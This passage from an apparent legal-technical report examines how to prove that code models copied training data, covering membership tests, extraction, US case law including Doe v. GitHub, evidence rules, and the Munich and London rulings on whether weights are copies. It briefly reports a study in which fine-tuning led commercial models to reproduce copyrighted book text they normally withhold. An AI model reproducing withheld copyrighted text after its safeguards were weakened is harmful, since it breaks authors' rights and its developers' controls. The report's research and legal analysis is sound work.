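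Searching the training data can still miss a file if the model was trained on its contents in another form. Developers now often have one model rewrite code before another trains on it, as CraneCode's developers did, and they may do so without intending to conceal anything. To answer an author's complaint, a developer would need records that link each rewritten file to its source.

Membership tests can fail when the wording of a file differs from the version the model trained on. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on paraphrases that kept the meaning of a text collection, then ran nine tests using the original wording. The tests performed much worse than when the model had trained on the originals. The paraphrasing left code blocks unchanged, so the study did not test rewritten programs. Li and colleagues instead altered the code being tested, renaming the variables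 in functions from the training data and changing about a fifth of the lines. On StarCoder2-7B, the AUC of the simplest test fell from 0.608 to 0.466, which means the test tended to rank the altered functions as slightly less likely to be training data than code the model had never trained on.

### Looking for memory inside the network

Huang and colleagues found no single place where a model stored memorized text, so an expert with access to the weights may have no one location to check for a file. In their experiment with the opening of *Harry Potter*, the information behind the memorized words was spread across many tokens, and much of it was abstract. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account, the model also produced the memorized words when the prompt named "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one, Privet Drive", so it was responding to something like the idea of a family in that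 story.

They also tested three "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a memorized passage, on 90 sequences of at least fifty tokens. Slightly different prompts drew out 10 to 15 more memorized tokens than the original ones. So even if a developer has applied such a method and shows that a prompt no longer reproduces a function, the model may still have memorized it.

Another approach uses the curvature of the loss, which influence functions also rely on. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) starts from the idea that weight directions used by many examples have high average curvature, because changing them harms many predictions, while a direction that matters only for one memorized passage is nearly flat on average. The researchers estimate the curvature with K-FAC, remove the flat directions, and check whether the model can still recite. In one example,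 the original model continued a table of Spanish verb forms with "considero" and "consideras", while the edited model drifted to a different verb, "estudiar". A competing method made the model repeat the word "measure", so the curvature edit did less damage to the model's writing in this example.

This could in principle help show whether a disputed output was memorized. If the model stops producing a function after the edit but still solves similar problems, it was probably reciting that function. But the edit changes the whole model, so the function may also disappear because the model has become slightly worse at programming. The published demonstrations cover memorized text in bulk and give no error rate for a single passage of code.

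Work on image generators suggests that curvature may be a poor guide to individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a different measure, how sharply the loss changes as the input changes. This can show when a model starts to memorize during training, but not how many copies it makes of a particular image. For that, the paper instead compares models trained with and without the image.

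Before the weight edit could be used as evidence, someone would have to test it on functions that a code model is known to have memorized and on functions that the model can write without having trained on them, and count the errors in each group.

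## What a claim over copied output must prove

Extraction runs, membership tests and canaries establish facts about a model, but a lawsuit depends on facts about a particular work and defendant. Under US law, the owner must first prove ownership of a valid copyright. The Middle District of Tennessee restated this requirement in *Brunson v. Capitol CMG, Inc* (2021), a dispute with music publishers. The owner must also prove copying, a term lawyers use for both copying in fact and substantial similarity. Substantial similarity means the defendant took enough of the work's protected expression to infringe.

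### Ownership and access

Ownership is often harder to prove for open-source code than for a novel. A project may have hundreds of contributors, each of whom owns the lines they wrote unless they have signed them over. A contributor who pasted in a function from elsewhere owns nothing in it. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the owner of a US work has had to wait for the Copyright Office to act on a registration application before suing for infringement, and few open-source programmers register. A project's commit history helps prove ownership, but none of the technical methods does.

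Owners seldom have direct proof of copying in fact, such as an admission or an agent's session log. Courts let them prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features that copying would explain. For a code model, the obvious evidence of access is its training data. The programmers who sued over GitHub Copilot alleged that it was trained on all available public GitHub repositories. If that is right, anyone with a public project on the site at the time can show access without a membership test. Owners of leaked or private code need such tests most, because they have the least other evidence of access.

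A plaintiff who proves access must still show the same degree of similarity. Until 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted weaker similarity where proof of access was strong. It dropped that rule in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", partly because so much is now available online that access means little. The same concern applies to a developer that trained on everything public, because the old rule would have let the owner of any public work rely on weaker similarity.

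### Independent creation and striking similarity

Two people can each hold a copyright in the same words. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", and by some magic composed it again, would be its author. Proof of independent creation therefore defeats a claim of copying.

The defence of independent creation depends on where the defendant's version came from, so good faith is not enough. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison had unknowingly copied "He's So Fine", a song he already knew, when he composed "My Sweet Lord". If courts reason about models in the same way, a developer can't avoid liability by showing that nobody intended the model to memorize a function.

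Counterfactual comparison tests whether a model would produce the same output without training on a file, which is slightly different from whether it copied the file. A programmer who copies a file has copied it even if they could have written the same lines unaided. So if a developer retrains the model without the file and gets the same output, the result weakens the case for copying but does not prove independent creation.

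In *Selle v. Gibb*, a 1984 appeal about the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", proving copying by striking similarity alone required similarities that ruled out coincidence, independent creation and a common source. Ronald Selle had written a similar song, and an expert testified that the two could not have been written independently. But the expert would not say that only copying could explain the resemblance, and Selle lost.

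For code, it is hard to rule out that the output and the claimant's code both came from a common source, as widely copied snippets often do. LiCoEval's test tries to exclude independent creation, but it does not address this possibility.

### Filtering out what copyright does not protect

Copyright protects the expression of an idea and leaves the idea free for others to use. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a bookkeeping manual in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), reprinted in Open Casebook's *What is Protected?*. Selden's method put the accounts of a day, a week or a month on a single page or two facing pages. Baker used a similar plan with different columns and headings, and the Court held that the copyright in Selden's book gave no monopoly over the system it explained.

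The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, turned this principle into a procedure for software in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Computer Associates sold a job scheduler with a component called ADAPTER, which let it run on different operating systems. A programmer who moved to Altai brought ADAPTER's source code along and copied it into a rival component, OSCAR, where it made up about 30% of the code. Altai's management found out only when Computer Associates sued. Altai then locked the copied code away, excluded that programmer from the project, and had eight others write a new version.

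Altai had to pay $364,444 for the first version. The court judged the rewrite using a procedure now called abstraction-filtration-comparison. In the abstraction step, the court describes the original program at several levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines. In the filtration step, it removes whatever copyright does not protect at each level, including ideas, steps that efficiency dictates, public-domain material, and anything that hardware, compatibility or ordinary programming practice forces on the programmer. In the comparison step, it looks for the remaining material in the accused program. Hardly any of ADAPTER's remaining expression appeared in the rewritten OSCAR, so Altai won on that version.

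Blanchard's rewrite of chardet had a similar purpose to Altai's rewrite, but it was done differently, in that Claude read some of the old files and Blanchard had written most of the old detector. Under *Altai*, those facts help Pilgrim prove copying in fact. They don't settle whether any protected expression survived, and Fontana said nobody had identified any.

Filtration would remove most of Quake's square root function. Fast estimation of 1/√x is an idea, and the shift, the subtraction and the Newton step are a method. The constant 0x5F3759DF is very strong evidence of copying, but a court might well treat it as part of the method, because its purpose is to make the estimate accurate. That would leave mainly the comments, some names such as `threehalfs`, and a commented-out second Newton step. Copilot's output in 2021 included the comments, so id Software would have had protected material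 to point to. StarCoder2's version, which has the same constant but different variable names, supports an inference of copying almost as strongly but contains much less protected material.

Token detectors such as JPlag are poorly suited to this analysis. They ignore names and comments, which often remain after filtration, and score structure, some of which filtration removes. A JPlag score can therefore be high because of elements the court will set aside, or low even though comments were copied. A side-by-side comparison by someone who has done the filtering is better evidence of substantial similarity than any of the scores.

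How much protected code must have been copied is a matter of judgement. In *Oracle v. Google*, a jury found that Google had infringed the copyright in `rangeCheck`, nine lines of Java that check whether a range of positions fits inside a list. Joshua Bloch had written the function at Sun Microsystems and later worked on Android at Google. The trial judge, who could program, remarked that he had often written similar code. The Federal Circuit still refused in 2014 to treat the copying as too trivial to count, though the parties had agreed on damages of zero. Nine lines would usually be too short for a researcher's fifty-token test, which needs both a prefix and a suffix.

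When there are few ways to write something, the Ninth Circuit requires the two works to be virtually identical. A plaintiff suing over short, simple code therefore needs the closest match, even though a match is the weakest evidence of where such code came from.

Behavioural matches are weaker still at this stage. Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing* describes a dispute between Oracle and Rimini Street, which supports Oracle's customers. The trial court had treated Rimini's programs as derivative works because they interacted with Oracle's software and were useful only with it. The Ninth Circuit vacated that part of the ruling because working with a program is different from incorporating its expression. The kind of functional memorization that Meeus and colleagues measured may expose confidential logic, which is a matter for trade-secret law. But when two functions behave alike and are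 written differently, the filter has usually already removed what they share.

The Ninth Circuit adds an "intrinsic test", in which the jury judges overall similarity subjectively. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) reports that two judges wrote opinions sharply criticizing the test in an appeal over a tattoo of Miles Davis by the artist Kat Von D, though the court still applied it. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that a larger panel has since heard argument on ending the test. If the court ends the test, expert comparison of the protected parts will carry more weight.

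The table matches the technical methods to what an infringement plaintiff has to prove.

| Element | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Commit history, registration | Copies circulate under other people's names |
| Access | Disclosed training data, canaries, membership tests | Membership tests have no sound error rate on closed models |
| Copying in fact | Extraction with controls, a reference model, session logs | Common code, and many copies of one snippet |
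| Substantial similarity of protected expression | Comparison of the texts after filtration | Automatic scores include unprotected parts |

Influence functions belong in the third row, but nobody has measured how often they attribute a piece of code to the wrong source. A duplication filter's report can do little more than identify candidates for the comparison in the last row.

### The complaint against Copilot

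The only appellate ruling on a code model's output came in a case that did not claim copyright infringement. In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI model behind it. Their main claim was under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright management information (CMI), such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. It also prohibits distributing works knowing that someone has removed their CMI. For either violation, the defendant must know, or have reason to know, that the act will help or hide infringement.

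The DMCA appeals to open-source authors because most courts let them sue without registering their copyright, and a successful plaintiff can choose damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation instead of proving a loss. The complaint estimated 3.6 million violations, or $9 billion at the minimum rate. It assumed that each of 1.2 million Copilot users had received one unlawful output, and that each output broke the law three times by leaving out the name, the notice and the licence. The estimate treats matches as violations, although GitHub's study had classed most of the matches it found as routine.

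The early examples were weak for the same reason. One was `isPrime`, a function that checks whether a number is prime. According to the defendants' motion, which HackerNoon reposted, the complaint called Copilot's version "substantially similar" to one in the textbook *Think JavaScript*. The defendants argued that by alleging similarity, the programmers had admitted the output was not identical and so had "pled themselves out of court". They also objected that the programmers had not identified the works that had lost their CMI. `isPrime` is a standard exercise, and an infringement claim over it would probably have failed on independent creation or filtration.

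Judge Jon Tigar of the Northern District of California let part of the DMCA claim proceed in 2023. The programmers had adequately alleged that the defendants designed their programs to remove copyright management information (CMI) from the output, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (2024). But the plaintiffs could not seek damages, because none had shown Copilot producing their own code.

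The amended complaint added a fifth plaintiff and examples of output matching code that three of the five had published, including code under the MIT licence. It also alleged that output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often" a modification. The Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024) quotes the complaint's explanation that a modification was either a near-identical copy with "semantically insignificant variations" or a modified copy that recreated the same algorithm. In clone terms, the claim covered everything from copies with renamed variables to new programs that used the same method. That breadth made the claim vulnerable to the rule that Tigar then adopted.

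### Must the copy be identical?

Tigar held that a claim under section 1202(b) requires an identical copy. The programmers filed another complaint, this time citing research on memorization, and he dismissed the claim again in June 2024. The research had found that Copilot seldom emitted memorized code in ordinary use and did so mostly when prompted with long excerpts that closely resembled its training data. Tigar thought this showed only a theoretical possibility of a match. Extraction evidence mattered most at this point in the case, and it failed because the experimenters had measured what a determined user could elicit rather than what the court wanted to know, which was what ordinary users would receive.

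District judges disagreed about the identicality rule, so in September 2024 Judge Tigar sent the question to the Ninth Circuit before the rest of the case was decided. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* reports that he called it a "controlling question of law".

In their *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025), the programmers argued from the statute's text, context and purpose that no identical copy is needed. The text helps them, since section 1202(b) doesn't contain the word "identical". The technology also helps them, because if only exact copies count, anyone who strips a copyright notice can escape liability by also renaming one variable, and a model may do this without anyone intending it. The programmers also accused the defendants of deliberately removing copyright management information from licensed code and knowingly distributing copies without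 it. Trade groups for authors and publishers filed a brief in support.

Opponents of the programmers' reading worried that it would turn a narrow law against removing notices into a general duty to credit one's influences. Authors Alliance (2025), a group of authors who favour broad access to their work, argued that section 1202(b) covers exact copies or large excerpts but not new adaptations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had also filed a brief against the programmers' reading. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, gives the EFF's view that the programmers were stretching the provision into a new source of liability. Programmers who write a function resembling someone else's leave out that person's name, and this is usually proper.

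Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, recommends an identicality rule specifically for language models. Bersh argues that courts have read the intent requirement so loosely that it hardly limits the statute, and that statutory damages make this dangerous. When output exactly matches training data, the removal is clear and the developer had the technical means to avoid it. But the small edits that defeat a duplication filter would also take the output outside Bersh's rule, so developers would escape liability for copying that is harder to detect.

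### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means facing a real injury. At the argument in February 2026, Judge Eric Miller told the programmers' lawyer that to meet this requirement they would need to show a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" of their code being reproduced without attribution, Courthouse News reported. The complaint now contained examples of Copilot reproducing the plaintiffs' own code "essentially verbatim". In an opinion by Miller on 16 September 2026, the panel found standing because the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

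At that stage, a few examples may be enough for a court, and the claimant doesn't have to prove how often the model copies. McDermott (2026) reports in *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that on 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit revived another suit against OpenAI, brought by two publishers, that a trial judge had dismissed for lack of standing.

The programmers lost on the statute itself. According to the Ninth Circuit, their allegations showed that Copilot and Codex create new works that never contained the CMI, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes the panel as saying that someone who makes a new work and leaves out the information "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything". The panel did not want to turn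 "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims".

The panel's reasoning is harder on plaintiffs than Tigar's in one respect. Better extraction evidence could have saved the claim under an identicality rule, but under the panel's rule even "essentially verbatim" output was not enough, because the claim still lacked an act of removal. In another respect the panel's reasoning is more generous, because a single changed token does not defeat a claim if there is evidence that the defendant removed a notice from a real copy.

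Similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), the panel recognized this, and also that similar works are not automatically immune. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief on the defendants' side, so this is a concession against interest. An expert might prompt a model with the opening lines of many files whose text it has memorized. If the model regularly reproduced the other comments and the code but skipped the copyright notice, that pattern would suggest that the developer had deleted notices before training. Output from the middle of a function would not suggest this, because no notice would appear there.

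The programmers' other theory, known as the input theory, was that the defendants removed CMI before training. Their lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, told the judges that the defendants had trained the programs "to ignore or remove the CMI". The judges refused to consider the theory because the programmers had forfeited it by not properly raising it. The panel said their "complaint is not about training."

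Another plaintiff may properly plead that the developer removed notices from its training files, and would then need the developer's records of how it prepared them. Evidence from open models can help either side. Licence texts were among the passages that StarCoder2 completed most often, so its training data must have retained many notices, but this doesn't show how OpenAI prepared the data for Codex.

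### What the ruling leaves open

The panel did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes, whether training on open-source code is fair use, or whether anyone broke the licences. Karen Sandler, director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, an open-source charity, told Vaughan-Nichols that "it's very easy to overread this decision" and that the panel acknowledged that generating code may infringe. Fair use could excuse copying even if an owner proved every element of infringement. The Supreme Court accepted that defence in 2021 for about 11,500 lines of Java declarations that Google copied into Android.

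Two claims for breach of contract remain. Duane O'Brien of the Open Source Initiative pointed out after the ruling that the licence claim was still before the district court. This claim also depends on similarity, because the MIT licence requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. The programmers need to show that an output is a copy or a substantial portion, but not that anyone removed a notice.

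The programmers have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review the DMCA ruling, unless a party sought rehearing or more time. Anthropic, the defendant in a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, told a California judge about the ruling the day after it appeared, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The judge had not ruled on the question when PayAuthors wrote in October.

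### More likely than not

A plaintiff in a civil case must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely true than false. That is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it may seem to make a test with a 1% false positive rate more than sufficient. Whether it does depends on how likely the claim was before the test. If that prior probability is π, a positive result makes the claim more likely than not only when

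$$\pi>\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}+\text{FPR}}.$$

The table applies this to error rates from the earlier sections.

| Test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Prior needed | What a flag would make likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeus and colleagues' judge model | 68% | 1% | 1.4% | Two functions behave alike |
| The same judge, stricter setting | 49% | 0.1% | 0.2% | Two functions behave alike |
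| Banaei and colleagues' test, document inserted once | 3.8% | 1% | 21% | The document was in the training data |
| TraWiC, single Python files | 89% | 28% | 24% | The file was in the training data |

TraWiC finds most of the real cases, but its flags are weaker evidence than those from Banaei and colleagues' test, which misses nearly all of them. For a public repository that a developer probably collected, the prior may already exceed 24%, and the test then mainly confirms what the court would have believed anyway. For a private file whose leak would be unusual, the claim remains improbable even after a flag from either membership test. The first two rows start from better odds but address only equivalence, which falls well short of establishing copying in fact.

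Ordinary evidence raises the prior probability of copying. A commit showing that an employee pasted in a suggestion, or a comment that repeats the plaintiff's spelling mistake, may help more than a better classifier. The jury should also hear how many files the plaintiff scanned before choosing the flagged ones.

An expert who multiplies the chances of a match token by token gets a valid result only if the tokens are independent and someone has measured those chances. In *People v. Collins*, a California robbery case, the prosecutor multiplied guessed frequencies for a couple's features, such as a beard and a yellow car, and told the jury that the odds against another such couple were twelve million to one. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968 because the frequencies had no basis and the features were not independent. Code tokens are even less independent than those features,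 because the choice of a library largely determines the next several lines.

Courts also apply the standard of proof to each element separately, which favours plaintiffs. Suppose a jury thinks it 70% likely that the plaintiff wrote the original function and, independently, 70% likely that the model copied it. The plaintiff can win even though the chance that both are true is 49%.

### Expert and machine-generated evidence

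Before an expert can testify to a jury, the judge must find that the testimony meets Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the party calling the expert must show that all of this is more likely than not. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions judges may consider, including whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether scientists generally accept it, what its error rate is, and whether standards control its use.

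Extraction with matched controls does well on these questions. The expert sets the false positive rate before the test, another expert can repeat it on the same model, and the result concerns the disputed passage. The opposing side will ask about the controls and how many prompts failed. It may also ask whether the tested version of the model produced the output, and an expert who can't answer will have trouble meeting the last part of the rule.

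Xu and colleagues' test for striking similarity has published error rates only for WizardCoder and Poro. An expert who used it on a 2026 assistant would need to explain why rates from much weaker models still apply. More generally, there is no agreed standard for which similarity measure and threshold an expert should use.

A membership test on a closed commercial model should be the hardest evidence to use in court. If Zhang, Das and colleagues are right, its false positive rate for the disputed file is unknown and outsiders cannot measure it. A judge could exclude the test for that reason, or admit it and let the defendant run it on similar files in front of the jury, as in Rezaei and Liu's imagined trial. Influence scores also lack a known false positive rate.

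A known error rate makes a method easier to admit as evidence, but it doesn't make the result sufficient to prove copying. A court could reasonably admit Meeus and colleagues' judge model at its 1% setting and still rule, at the end of the plaintiff's case, that no jury could find copying from the model's flag alone.

A company could offer a printout in which a language model rates two functions as equivalent, with no expert witness and only an employee to testify that they ran the program. Rule 901 already requires evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but judges often apply it lightly. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the reliability requirements of Rule 702 if a witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. Simple scientific instruments would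 be exempt. If adopted, the rule can't take effect before December 2027.

Under such a rule, a Copilot log would probably still be easy to admit as evidence of when someone accepted a suggestion, since recording a time takes no expertise. A program's conclusion that one function derives from another would need proof that the program makes that judgement reliably on code like the code in dispute. The owner of a private codebase who relied on the judge model would have to produce new proof of its reliability on such code.

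## Whether a model that memorizes is itself a copy

The programmers who sued over Copilot complained about its output, but they could also have claimed that the model's weights contained copies of their code. If a court agreed, the developer would have infringed by creating the model, and anyone who downloaded the weights would make another copy, even if no user ever prompted the model for the code. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* gives the example of a company that downloads an open model to its own server. The company would be copying works that its staff may never see. A duplication filter would be no defence, because it changes only what users receive, not the weights. But if the weights hold only information from which the model can assemble the code when given a particular prompt, an output may infringe while the model itself probably does not.

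US courts have not decided whether a model that memorizes a work is itself a copy of it. They have rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, so a claimant needs evidence about a particular work. In 2025 the US Copyright Office said that because weights are fixed in a tangible medium, anything they contain is a fixed copy too, but it cited no case for this. Even if the Office is right, fair use might excuse the copy.

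### The case for calling the weights a copy

In US law, a copy is a material object in which someone has fixed a work, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine's help if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model with memorized material fits this description. They say a model has memorized a specific piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. The reconstruction can use any method, including ones no ordinary user would try, but a paraphrase or a pattern learned from many examples does not count as memorization.

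They conclude that a model that meets all four conditions is a copy of that material, as copyright law uses the term. The model became a copy during training, so later prompts do not change that. They do not say that such copies infringe, and they take no side in the pending lawsuits.

The definition sets no limit on effort, so a passage meets the first condition whether the model produces it on the first request or only after a million attempts. A court may well treat the two cases differently.

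### What an extraction brings to the model

In February 2026, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, replied in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that extraction does not show that a model contains a copy. Their main objection is that experimenters use prior knowledge of the work to extract it. Researchers who extracted *The Great Gatsby* from a model, for example, prompted it with passages from the book. A PDF reader needs no such help and opens every file the same way for any user, whereas an extraction attack is noisy and often fails.

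They also doubt that theory can fill the gap. Proofs by Feldman and others show that an accurate model may have to retain information about individual training examples, but they don't identify which information, and copyright protects only expression. Some of the proofs also assume an observer who already knows a good deal about the data. So in their view, the evidence shows that the weights hold information from which a user could make a copy with additional effort.

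Haviv and colleagues accept that a model can be a copy, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training data and labels a new item by finding the most similar training example. For language models, they want a neutral procedure for recovering a work from the model, one that contains no information about the work itself, just as a PDF reader doesn't, but nobody has yet devised one. Until then, they would judge copyright risk by a model's outputs, asking whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether similar output would arise without access to the original.

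Some of this is hard to dispute. Image generators can draw Super Mario in scenes that, as far as the researchers know, no training picture shows, so a model can infringe without memorizing any particular image. However, the last of their four questions is the counterfactual one, which only the developer of a commercial model could answer properly, so judging outputs alone still requires the difficult evidence. It also means that if a developer publishes weights from which any downloader can extract a work, the work's owner has no claim against the developer until someone extracts it.

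The matched controls described earlier partly answer the objection about prior knowledge by showing whether the prompt alone could have produced the passage. They do not settle whether a court should treat material that the prompt alone could not have produced as a copy.

### MP3s, locked files and toothpicks

Both sides argue largely by analogy. Those who consider the model a copy point out that an MP3 file is a copy of a recording even though it discards part of the original, so a few wrong words in a model's version of a novel should not matter. Haviv and colleagues say that an MP3 counts as a copy because standard software can play it. Llama 3.1 70B comes close to this for one book, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from the novel's opening words, researchers extracted it with greedy decoding, which involves no knowledge of the book, and got the same text on all the hardware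 they tried. Most differences from their British edition were formatting changes and American spellings.

The comparison to a compressed file fails for most of a model's training data. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said the company had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per image, far too little to store them all, although the model could hold a few in detail. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that some parts of the picture are sharp. A claim that a model is a copy therefore has to be argued work by work.

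The economist Tyler Cowen went further than Chiang when The New York Times sued OpenAI. Cowen joked that even a toothpick contains the day's lead article, if you measure its length in exactly the right unit and translate the digits into English. The joke works because the measuring instructions carry the entire article. How much a prompter has to supply to a model can be calculated. If the model gives a passage probability p after some prompt, the number of further yes-or-no hints needed to single out that passage is about

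$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

A passage that the model produces with a probability of one half needs one hint, or one bit. The *Da Vinci Code* passages with a probability of 10⁻²¹ need about 70. If such a passage has the usual fifty tokens, or about 37 words, it takes up roughly 1,600 bits in a plain text file. Someone using a toothpick, which holds no information about the text, would need all 1,600 bits as hints. Not all of the saving comes from memorization, because a language model can predict much of any English sentence, so the saving should again be compared with that for passages the model has never seen.

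Haviv and colleagues give the example of an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. It contains as much information as the readable file, but arguably it is not a copy. The analogy fits memorized passages that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract, but not passages that a model produces when given the first line of a published novel or the signature of a public function, because anyone can look up those prompts.

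Their other example is a hard drive with a deleted file that an expert could still reconstruct using invasive techniques and prior knowledge. This analogy may work against them, because deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is. Until the computer overwrites the data, ordinary recovery software can often restore the file exactly, and most people would say that the document was still on the drive. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (March 2026) reported that fine-tuning led commercial models to reproduce long passages of copyrighted books that they normally withhold, and presented this as evidence that the weights store copies. Cooper has criticized the study's headline figure.

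*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that US courts will avoid choosing an analogy and will instead find that a model contains a copy of a work if the work is straightforward to extract. Cooper wrote this essay with Mark Lemley, a law professor who has represented AI companies in copyright cases, and its test is narrower than the one in Cooper's essay with Grimmelmann. For example, most of what Llama 3.1 70B memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* would not come out even in 100,000 attempts per passage, so extracting it is hardly straightforward. Lemley and Cooper call the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy.

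### Rulings in Munich and London

Two European courts addressed this question within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. Klos (2025) reports that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the hearing focused on whether the models had memorized them. GEMA said ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries.

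According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It held that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, and that outputting the lyrics was another. The EU exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, did not protect OpenAI. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that it covered the copies made in preparing the training material but not the training of the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany.

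The court's inference from output to weights is sound on these facts. Training on the lyrics was conceded, so reproducing such long and distinctive text cannot plausibly be coincidence, and the simple prompts cannot have supplied it. GEMA did not have to locate the lyrics inside the network, which would have been impossible. The objection of Haviv and colleagues is weakest in a case like this one. Their legal point, that retrievable information need not be a copy, remains open, and the Munich Higher Regional Court can take it up in the pending appeal.

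Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It still claimed that Stability had brought an infringing article, the model, into the country. Getty had to show, among other things, that the model was an "infringing copy". The judge, Joanna Smith, found that the model stored none of Getty's works and that its weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted by IRIS Merlin).

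The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA proved that the models would reproduce particular lyrics. Getty's most striking outputs showed its watermark, and Haviv and colleagues note that Getty obtained them with prompts that imitated the grammar and structure of its own captions. A watermark on a new picture is evidence that a model trained on Getty's pictures, but not that it stores any particular one of them.

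Getty's argument on appeal would make this evidence unnecessary. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, provided that making the article in the UK would have infringed copyright. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because this was a question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, High Court). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gives the week of 9 November 2026 for the Court of Appeal hearing. Even if Getty wins, the ruling may cover only part of Stability's business, because Stability distributes weights in the UK only for the downloadable version of the model, while the web version runs on servers abroad (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

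### The EU Court of Justice

The Munich court saw no need to consult the EU Court of Justice, and the first generative AI case to reach that Court is unlikely to settle whether a model that memorizes is a copy. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court, recommended that it refuse to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). GEMA had such evidence from the start, and a claimant without it never reaches the question of whether the model's weights contain a copy.

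In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar discussed the training questions anyway and took the view that training involves acts of reproduction, but he warned that some of these views were provisional. The Court does not have to follow his advice. If it does, it will not rule on trained models in this case.

Szpunar focused on how Gemini searches the web and bases its answers on the articles it finds. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this could infringe publishers' rights if, for instance, an answer lets readers skip the article. A coding assistant with web access can likewise fetch a function from a public repository and paste it into a program. That may be copying, but it is not evidence of what the model's weights contain, so an expert has to switch off the search tool to prove memorization.

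### What carries over to code

Copyright protects lyrics and novels broadly because they consist largely of expressive choices. Haviv and colleagues call this thick protection and contrast it with the thin protection of works dominated by facts or functional elements, which only literal or nearly identical copying infringes. Much code gets only thin protection, for the reasons that led the *Altai* court to filter out its unprotected elements. Claiming that a model is a copy of such a program therefore means claiming that it contains the program's protected expression nearly word for word. Extraction tests measure this, so the technical test fits the legal question better for code than for a novel, whose characters and plot can survive complete rewording. A model that has only functionally memorized a program, in the sense of Meeus and colleagues, would rarely count as a copy of it.

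The code that models memorize best often has the least copyright protection. Licence texts, which made up most of what StarCoder2 reproduced in one group of duplicated snippets, are meant to be copied, and import lines mostly follow from the libraries a program needs. Excluding such material from an extraction rate would leave a much smaller share of files that the weights could be a copy of. The Quake square root function would probably still count if the model also reproduced its comments. Haviv and colleagues observe that expression can lose protection when it becomes a functional standard, but popularity alone does not remove protection.

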